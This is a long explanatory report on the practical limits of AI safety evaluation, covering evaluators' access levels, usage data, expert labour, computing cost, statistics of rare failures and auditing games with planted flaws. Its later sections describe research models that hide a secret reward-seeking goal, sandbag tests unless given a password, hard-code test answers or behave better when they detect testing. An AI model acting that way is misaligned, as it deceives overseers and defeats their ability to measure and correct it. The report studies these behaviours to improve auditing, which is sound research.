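# Practical limits on AI safety evaluation: access to assistants, usage data, skill and computing cost

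## What an evaluation needs and who carries it out

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves to find out whether it could cause harm. Developers use the results to decide whether a product is ready for release, and regulators and the public use them to judge where the product is safe to rely on. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define evaluation as the assessment of a system's capabilities, robustness or impact. Capabilities are what the system can do, robustness is how consistently it behaves acceptably, including in situations new to it, and impact is its effect on the people and institutions around it.

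On their account, an evaluator picks a target, such as the chance that a system misleads its user, decides how to measure it, and compares the result with a threshold for what counts as safe enough. Every step involves value judgements. Misinformation, for example, could be measured as the share of answers that are false or the share of users who believe them, and a product might do well on one measure and badly on the other.

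A test of this kind needs access to a system, some knowledge of how people use it, people who know how to test it, and money for computing. Evaluators often lack at least one of these.

### The model and the assistant

A model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is the product people use, which combines a model with instructions, tools, memory, filters and an interface. Gabriel and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for agents that plan and carry out actions for a user, but their points about evaluation also apply to ordinary chat products. Developers also sell access to the model without most of the product around it, through an application programming interface (API) that lets other software send text to the model and collect its replies.

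The layers around a model can be substantial. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described two that matter for users at risk of suicide. One is the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, including guidance on sensitive topics. The other is a classifier, a small separate model that scans live conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and triggers a banner with helplines. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT also has a specially trained model that writes short "safety summaries" of worrying things a user said in earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses them when a serious risk comes up later. Someone who tests the bare model through the API measures none of these layers. For example, the benchmark tests in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of the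 mental-health chatbot Ash, ran on the model alone, with no system prompt, safety classifier or crisis banner.

How much the layers change a model's behavior in practice is not settled. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, some through the API and some through the chat interface, and reports large differences between the two routes. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, made a similar comparison in August 2026 and found that, resource banners aside, models were not generally safer in the consumer app than through the API. Both results can be true if the layers alter behavior without reliably improving it, though 56 conversations is a small sample for the first result.

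### Who evaluates

Internal evaluators are a developer's own staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) observed that, as of January 2024, they did most of the evaluation of proprietary and unreleased systems, and their employers chose what to publish. Gabriel and colleagues think developers, who know most about what they are building, should have primary responsibility for testing capabilities.

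External evaluators work outside the developer, with or without its agreement. Some are firms or nonprofits that sign contracts. Transluce, for example, signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for its mental-health evaluation and published a template of them. Developers can also fund outside researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a $5 million grant program that offers researchers access to models and technical support as well as funding, and lets them work and publish independently.

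Governments also have evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, lists the institute among the institutions behind SIM-VAIL, a test that put nine chatbots through 810 simulated conversations. Microsoft AI, itself a developer, was another, so the distinction between developers and outside evaluators is not always clear.

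Academics, journalists and advocacy groups can test any publicly sold assistant without asking permission. Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, tested Claude and recommended that teenagers not use it for mental-health advice. These evaluators are independent of the developer, but they have only the access that any customer has.

### A test of crisis conversations

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute test whether assistants respond safely when a user reveals a crisis slowly over a long conversation. As background, the paper cites a UK survey of 2,028 people, in which a third reported using AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation, and lawsuits that families in the United States have brought against developers over users' deaths.

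Length matters because a single alarming message is easier to answer well than a longer conversation. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but to only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those two sets of prompts differed in more than length, whereas Peart and colleagues kept the content the same and varied only how the user delivered it.

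An evaluation first needs skilled people to decide what a good reply is. Peart and colleagues recruited three community mental-health support workers, each with five to seven years' experience. Together they built nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. They also set a five-step scale for replies: no acknowledgement of distress, empathy, gentle advice to seek help, firm advice to seek help, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the workers then independently chose the reply they would expect in each scenario, once with the warning signs all in one message and once with them spread out. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases.

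Other teams have used far more expert labor. Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define and validate the 14 behaviors it scored. At Mpathic, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays for a suicide benchmark, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). But more experts do not necessarily produce a more reliable standard. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly because they weighted safety, engagement and cultural context differently.

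The evaluator next has to write the user's side of the conversation. Usage data, which are records of what people ask a deployed assistant and what it does in reply, would help with this, but Peart and colleagues worked without them. They wrote a script of 21 everyday messages, about what to cook or how to answer a friend, and added five cues such as poor sleep or lost appetite. In one version all five cues appear in the last message, and in the other, one appears every fifth turn. The support workers reviewed the cues for realism, but nobody could check how often real users talk this way. Real conversations can also run to thousands of turns over weeks.

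The Axios article *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its 157 simulated users more realistic.

An evaluation also needs access to the system being tested. Peart and colleagues reached six models through OpenRouter, a commercial service that resells API access, and ran them with no system prompt. Strictly speaking, they tested models rather than assistants, which they list as the study's first limitation. Transluce's agreements gave it privileged access to study how the apps differ from the APIs. But it could not test older models such as GPT-4o in the form most consumers had used, because the developers no longer offered those models in their apps.

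Evaluations need more computing because tests have to be repeated. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single run is weak evidence. Peart and colleagues tested each model under 19 conditions (nine scenarios in two versions, plus a control with no cues). They repeated each condition 100 times for three of the models, but only 30 times for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 5 because of higher API prices. This produced about 7,400 conversations instead of the 11,400 in a full set. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations across 77 model variants.

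An evaluation also needs a way to grade all these replies. Peart and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the first author scored 80 replies by hand as a check. Agreement was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the cues came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick also fell to between 3% and 6%. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%.

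The shortage of money did little to weaken the results. Peart and colleagues used a scale from −1 to +1 to measure the effect of spreading the cues. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.11 to 0.13 wide for the models with 30 repeats and 0.07 to 0.09 wide for the others, but all of them excluded zero. The missing system and usage data matter more, because extra repeats cannot show what ChatGPT's safety summaries would have changed or whether real users spread out their distress in this pattern.

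Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for applicants to its grant program, asks for much of what an outside team finds hardest to get. It says evaluators should test the consumer chatbot if that is where the risk lies, check simulated users against real usage where possible, involve clinicians, and have roughly 100 distinct items or more for complex conversations. Nine scenarios is far fewer. A developer is not a neutral judge of how outsiders should test its products, but Peart and colleagues themselves concede the points about the API and the scripted user.

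### Levels of access

Evaluators can have different levels of access to a system, and the usual names for these levels come from software testing. Casper and colleagues adapted them to AI and added a category for information about the system outside the model. Their definitions use four terms. Weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and activations are the values the network computes for a particular input. Gradients measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new examples.

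| Level of access | What the evaluator can reach | One thing it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Running a scripted crisis conversation and grading the replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Using those probabilities to guide a search for inputs that produce harmful replies |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | Fine-tuning the model to bring out dormant harmful capabilities |
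| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Tracing a failure back to the data or methods behind it |

An evaluator can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse. Transluce's anonymized usage patterns are an example of outside-the-box access, and they did not require access to any model's weights. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing alone is too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

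"Grey-box" has the least consistent meaning of these terms. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses it to mean access to the deployment (logs, system prompts, records of an agent's actions) without the weights or training data. Under that definition, the typical grey-box investigator is a company that has built a product on someone else's model. Casper and colleagues would count most of the same material as outside-the-box. Two evaluators who both report grey-box access may therefore have seen quite different material.

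### Four limits, named but not measured

Gabriel and colleagues name all four shortages in one sentence of section 19.4, "The Limits of Evaluation". Potential evaluators may be "lacking access to AI assistants or to relevant data", and the skill and computing cost of a test may also hold them back. The sentence ends a passage on how hard it is to foresee how people will use a general-purpose product. It is an informed observation rather than a finding. Most of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they had reason to know the problem firsthand, but they give no figure or citation and don't say which evaluators face which limit, or how often.

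Evaluators who work for the developer face these limits too. Many companies build assistants on models they license from others, so their staff may have access to the full product but not to the model's weights. Privacy restricts internal evaluators' use of real conversations. Anthropic drew the real conversations in its crisis tests from chats that users had submitted through a feedback button, and in separate research on how people use Claude, it checked its results by hand only on conversations that users had opted in to share. Developers may also lack the necessary skills. Studies of how people interact with assistants require experimental design, human participants and a suitable ethics review, and Gabriel and colleagues note that some of these "may be rare" in the organizations that develop assistants. OpenAI turned to outside psychiatrists and psychologists when it designed its safety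 summaries. Developers own or rent a great deal of computing power, but evaluation has to compete for it with training the next model and serving customers.

Internal staff still have the large advantage of being able to measure what happens in real use. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's handling of sensitive conversations had improved in production traffic as well as in tests. It has also estimated, as nobody outside the company could have, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

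Measuring the four limits takes several kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments can establish what even the most skilled evaluator could never learn from a given level of access, and how many trials are needed to detect a rare failure, but not how often evaluators face these situations. Controlled experiments, which vary an evaluator's access or skill and hold everything else fixed, are the best evidence of cause and effect, at least for the systems and tasks tested. Cost records give real prices for computing and expert labor, but only for tests that somebody could afford to run.

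Observing deployed assistants from outside shows how much a determined evaluator can do without the developer's help, and usage records show who can see real conversations and in what form. The main evidence on the terms developers set for outside access is case reports, some of them from embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Such reports are detailed, but it is hard to know how typical they are. Only surveys and counts of published work indicate how much evaluation is done overall, and they miss tests that developers never disclose.

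## Theory: what outputs alone cannot show, and how many tests are enough

An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs can prove that a system fails by producing a failure. Showing that it doesn't fail is much harder, because a system that fails rarely will also pass most tests. Casper and colleagues base their argument for deeper access on this asymmetry. They write that, in general, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

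### What deeper access adds

Their argument starts with the choice of inputs. Evaluators can't try every input, so they follow hunches about which ones matter, and those hunches bias the results. Black-box tests have a poor record of finding failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular phrase or cue. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. When an evaluator does find a failure, the outputs don't show which part of the system caused it. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

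White-box access makes the search for bad inputs more efficient. The evaluator can use gradients to find small changes to an input that would move the model toward a harmful reply, while a black-box tester has to guess. The evaluator can also alter the activations directly, which exposes some failures more easily than any text a person would think to type. Fine-tuning helps show whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a few examples can undo most of that refusal training, so a refusal in a black-box test is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

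White-box methods might also provide evidence that a failure cannot happen. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. The auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern if outputs are all they have. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor could train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is the paper's most attractive idea but also its least ready for use. Casper and colleagues conceded in 2024 that such methods were imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models was an open problem.

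Outside-the-box access mainly helps evaluators decide where to look. Finding good settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months, and the developer could share the ones it has already found. Evaluators can also use the developer's test results to concentrate on what it didn't test. Training data can reveal where a problem came from. For example, researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

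*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice, and that such access works for any type of model and carries fewer risks. The first point holds only if the evaluator queries the product people use, which tests through an API often don't do. Black-box evaluators can also borrow some white-box methods. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts found by gradient searches on open models.

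*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that hidden failures limit how accurately tests of a model's outputs can estimate its risk. The theorem concerns two models that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, where one is safe and the other harmful. Triggers make up a share e of the evaluator's tests and a larger share s of real use. After m random tests, the evaluator's estimate of the risk in use must be wrong by at least (sL/4)(1 − e)^m on average across the two models, where L is how much more harm the harmful model does on triggers than elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. If triggers are 1 in 10,000 tests but a tenth of real use, and L is 1, then 1,000 tests leave an average error of at least about 2.3 percentage points, which is large because the true risk is either zero or ten points.

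The bound is much weaker for an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier replies. It then depends on e instead of s and is tiny for rare triggers, unless someone has hidden the trigger with cryptography. Srivastava also proves that white-box probing can recover the risk, but the white-box evaluator in that framework is also allowed to sample from real use. Some of the apparent advantage of looking inside the model may therefore come from having usage data.

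All of this concerns the worst case. Only experiments can show how many real models have failures of this kind, and whether a team with the weights would catch more of them than an equally skilled team without them.

### Why developers refuse, and what might reassure them

The most obvious reason to refuse access is theft. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal its size and parts of its design. Activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct the weights themselves. Trade secrets can also leak through what evaluators remember, particularly when one firm evaluates several competitors.

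Some of the material is itself hazardous. Evaluators often want a version of the model without refusal training to test its full capabilities, and a dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack. Transcripts of internal tests may name specific pathogens or describe weaknesses in the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also notes that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

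Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may also limit auditors' access because an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which might damage the developer's reputation or make it legally liable. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

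Most of the proposed remedies keep the weights on the developer's servers. With a supervised interface, the evaluator submits a white-box analysis, and the developer's machines run it and return only the results. In one version, the evaluator develops the tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. Deciding which results are safe to return is hard. A small subset of the weights probably reveals little, but the product of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct parameters.

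Secure enclaves are sealed-off areas of a processor that can run a test without showing the weights to the evaluator or the test to the developer. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that were not in production. Evaluators could also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

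Confidentiality agreements are routine in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think auditors bound by such agreements might leak less than employees do, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

In principle, these measures protect reasonably well against theft and the loss of trade secrets. They do less to prevent embarrassment or liability, and an agreement between a developer and an evaluator does not mean that users have consented to strangers reading their conversations. Many of the people proposing these measures also work for organizations that want the access. Casper's co-authors include staff of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Brundage's include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, all of which test models.

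### Scales of access and assurance

To make negotiations clearer, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for testing dangerous capabilities. Each level covers access to the model, information about it, and time.

AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, but still gives evaluators much more than a customer gets. They can query the model before release, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), switch off its safety classifiers and test versions of it that have had no refusal training. AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data, see next-word probabilities and read a detailed description of the developer's test methods. AL3 adds access to the activations and gradients, the full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

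Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at AL3. In practice, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could provide AL2 today. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. None of the three levels includes records of users' conversations.

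Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of a company as a whole.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal information | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
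| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods unknown to the people who designed the checks |

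They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The table's last column is based on expert judgment, including analogies with financial auditing and arms control, and nobody has yet measured what an audit at each level catches.

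The confusion over what "grey-box" means carries over to the scales. AAL-1 includes the model's raw scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access. They also count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box.

### How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a system fails in a share p of conversations. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who wants to see at least one failure with confidence 1 − δ needs (1 − p)^n to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

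n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The number of tests is therefore about 3/p. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = −2.9957 / −0.000100005 ≈ 29,956,

or about 30,000 tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 46,000. If the system fails 1 time in 100, 299 tests are enough for 95%.

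By the same formula, if n tests produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A perfect score there only shows that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. In the crisis study by Peart and colleagues, a model that passed all 30 repeats of one condition could still have a failure rate as high as 9.5% in that condition.

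Kaur does not conclude that such test sets are useless. The same test set can be adequate for common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, seeing no failures in 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, which is very weak evidence.

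Seeing one failure takes fewer tests than estimating a failure rate or comparing two models. To estimate a rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, an evaluator needs about 100 failures, which takes about a million tests if the model fails 1 time in 10,000. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 tests of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has fallen from 1% in the old model to 0.5% in the new one.

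### Correlated tests and targeted searches

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and have the same chance of failure, that the grader catches every failure, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, about 37,000 tests are needed instead of 30,000. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, more tests of the same kind will not help.

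Independence is the assumption that evaluations break most often, because many test prompts are variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 tests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 tests are worth about 8,800 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but it shows how little information repeats can add. Peart and colleagues ran nine scenarios 100 times each, giving 900 conversations for each way of delivering the cues. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), those 900 would be worth about 18 independent conversations as evidence about crisis conversations in general, though they would still be good evidence about the nine scenarios.

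In a targeted search, evaluators look for failures and adapt each attempt to the last reply. This can find failures in an afternoon that random testing would miss in a year, but the number found can no longer be used to estimate a failure rate. Kaur argues that a whole campaign of this kind is one trial, however many prompts it contains. How strongly an unsuccessful campaign suggests that a model is safe depends on how often the same team would break unsafe and acceptable models. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. They would fall by only a third if the team instead broke 85% of acceptable models. To measure how often a team breaks unsafe models, evaluators have to try it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that developers often build such models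 but almost never report the results.

Evaluators who have a model's weights can search for failures and still estimate how often the model would normally produce them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations to make an unsafe copy that often gives harmful replies. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the copy. A reply that the copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The number of tests an evaluator needs therefore depends partly on the level of access. However, the experiments used small open models and single questions,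 and each estimate covers only the chance of a harmful reply to one particular question.

When a failure comes in degrees, evaluators can estimate how rare it is with fewer tests, using only the model's outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a 1-in-10,000 event can be broken into four steps that each have a 1-in-10 chance, and estimating each step takes far fewer tests. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. But they generated the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in use.

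### Why the mix of conversations matters

The failure rate in use depends on what people use the assistant for. It is the sum, over all kinds of conversation, of each kind's share of use times its failure rate:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

Suppose an assistant fails in 5% of crisis conversations and in no others. If crisis conversations are 0.1% of use, the overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.005%, or 50 failures per million conversations. If they are 1% of use, the overall rate is 0.05%, or 500 per million. A test of crisis conversations would give the same 5% in both cases, so an outside evaluator without usage data could measure that rate perfectly and still be wrong about the number of failures by a factor of ten.

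Knowing the mix also reduces the number of tests needed. An evaluator who sampled conversations at random from use would need about 60,000 to see a single failure at the lower rate, and about 6,000 at the higher one. Testing crisis conversations directly takes 59. The evaluator can then multiply the measured failure rate by the share of use, if that share is known. Developers could publish a table of shares at much less risk to privacy than transcripts, because it contains no conversations. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users is close to what the formula requires, but it measures the share of users rather than of conversations.

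Knowing the share of each kind of conversation is not enough, because failure rates also vary within a kind. In Peart and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 failed 41% of the time when the warning signs appeared together and 97% when they were spread out. If a tenth of real users spread them out, the combined rate is about 47%, and if nine tenths do, it is about 91%. Failure rates can also depend on wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase a question about spreading xenophobia 25 times, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst version. To find out how people in a crisis write, evaluators need real conversations or a good description of them.

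Public test sets are a poor stand-in for real queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may still resemble what attackers type. A clean result on one set of prompts doesn't limit how often an assistant could fail on another unless the evaluator has some reason to think the two sets are alike, and argument cannot supply the missing shares or failure rates.

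### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that each query produces the bad behavior, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A query that nearly always gets a refusal might still produce dangerous instructions once in 1,000 tries. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method tries to predict how high those probabilities will be.

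The evaluator takes the ten highest probabilities in the test set and transforms each one, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p). If the extremes follow a standard pattern from the statistics of rare events, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score, plotted against that score, forms a straight line. The evaluator fits this line, extends it to find the score that only, say, 1 query in 100,000 would exceed, and converts that score back into a probability.

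Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers.

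A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but an evaluator would learn nothing about the worst of 90,000 queries from passing 900 ordinary tests. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's next-word probabilities, which requires grey-box access. When they used outputs alone, they had to sample at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million replies in all.

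Their largest forecasts covered deployments about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while popular assistants handle billions of queries a day. The method also assumes the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest developers draw them from past usage or a small beta test, but outside evaluators usually cannot do either. Even then, the forecast can fail if attackers adapt to the model or people find new uses for it.

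## Controlled experiments: changing the evaluator's access or skill

To measure how much access helps, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see which evaluators can find it. They call this an auditing game and the flawed model a model organism, after the animals biologists use to study disease. Because the experimenters know what the flaw is, they can score each evaluator, which nobody can do in an audit of a real product.

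### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude with the secret goal of getting high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in training. These graders can have biases, so a model may earn high scores with answers people wouldn't want. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught the model about a set of 52 fictional biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes whether or not it belonged there.

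Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe three stages of training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model first learned about the biases from synthetic documents, then learned to exploit most of them in its answers. The researchers left a few biases out of the second stage because a model that exploited those without being trained to would seem to have a general goal and not just a set of habits. Finally, they trained the model to keep the goal secret when questioned.

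Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with its weights and a sample of its training data found the goal, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not. Marks told VentureBeat that audits like these take human teams a few days.

Several methods could expose the model's hidden goal. One was to search the training data by meaning. Another used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features people can interpret, and some of these features were active when the model was pursuing its goal. A third made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because the secrecy training had covered only the assistant's side of the conversation. This revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking the model to continue a text about the assistant did so in 11.4%. The last two methods are black-box, but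 they require an interface that lets the tester control more than the user's messages.

The result fits the case for deeper access, but the API team lacked both the weights and the data, so it isn't clear which kind of access mattered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to the training data. The sample was also very small. If one of the four teams was bound to fail through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the API team.

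The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and the two black-box methods almost never worked on it. One internal feature was active when the model exploited its biases. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game with human teams, however, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped such a team. The same planted goal was therefore harder to find from one model's outputs than from another's.

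### Widening access to the same models

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners changed an evaluation team's access while keeping the team and the models the same. Their paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. A red team trained five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the input contained a password. A blue team of three or four people had to identify those two.

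In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in the activations. It had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. The team did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase began.

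That small improvement was the net result of larger changes in both directions. With training access, the team's confidence that Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, was hiding its abilities rose from 25% to 96%. In the first phase, the team had reported that Cedar was the only one of the five models that should be deployed. Training access also led the team to clear one harmless model, but its confidence that the second sandbagging model was hiding its abilities fell from 93% to 49%, which turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

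Time was a serious constraint. The team never trained one of the harmless models, or the second sandbagging model on the security exercise where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues think this training would probably have corrected both verdicts and raised the score to four out of five. They also warn that success after the answers are known is weak evidence of what a team could have done without them. The probes would have somewhat improved the team's predictions in the first phase, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

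### Benchmarks with many planted behaviors

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, invented citations or a bias against AI regulation. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 attempts. It could always chat with the model. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

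| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three simple black-box tools, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three tools, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty (a white-box tool) | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the strongest training against confessing. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations to push its replies in some direction, hurt the agent's performance most when the direction was honesty. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

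Even accurate evidence often did little to help the agent. Some models had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In other cases a tool made a large difference. On one group of models, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two improved black-box tools.

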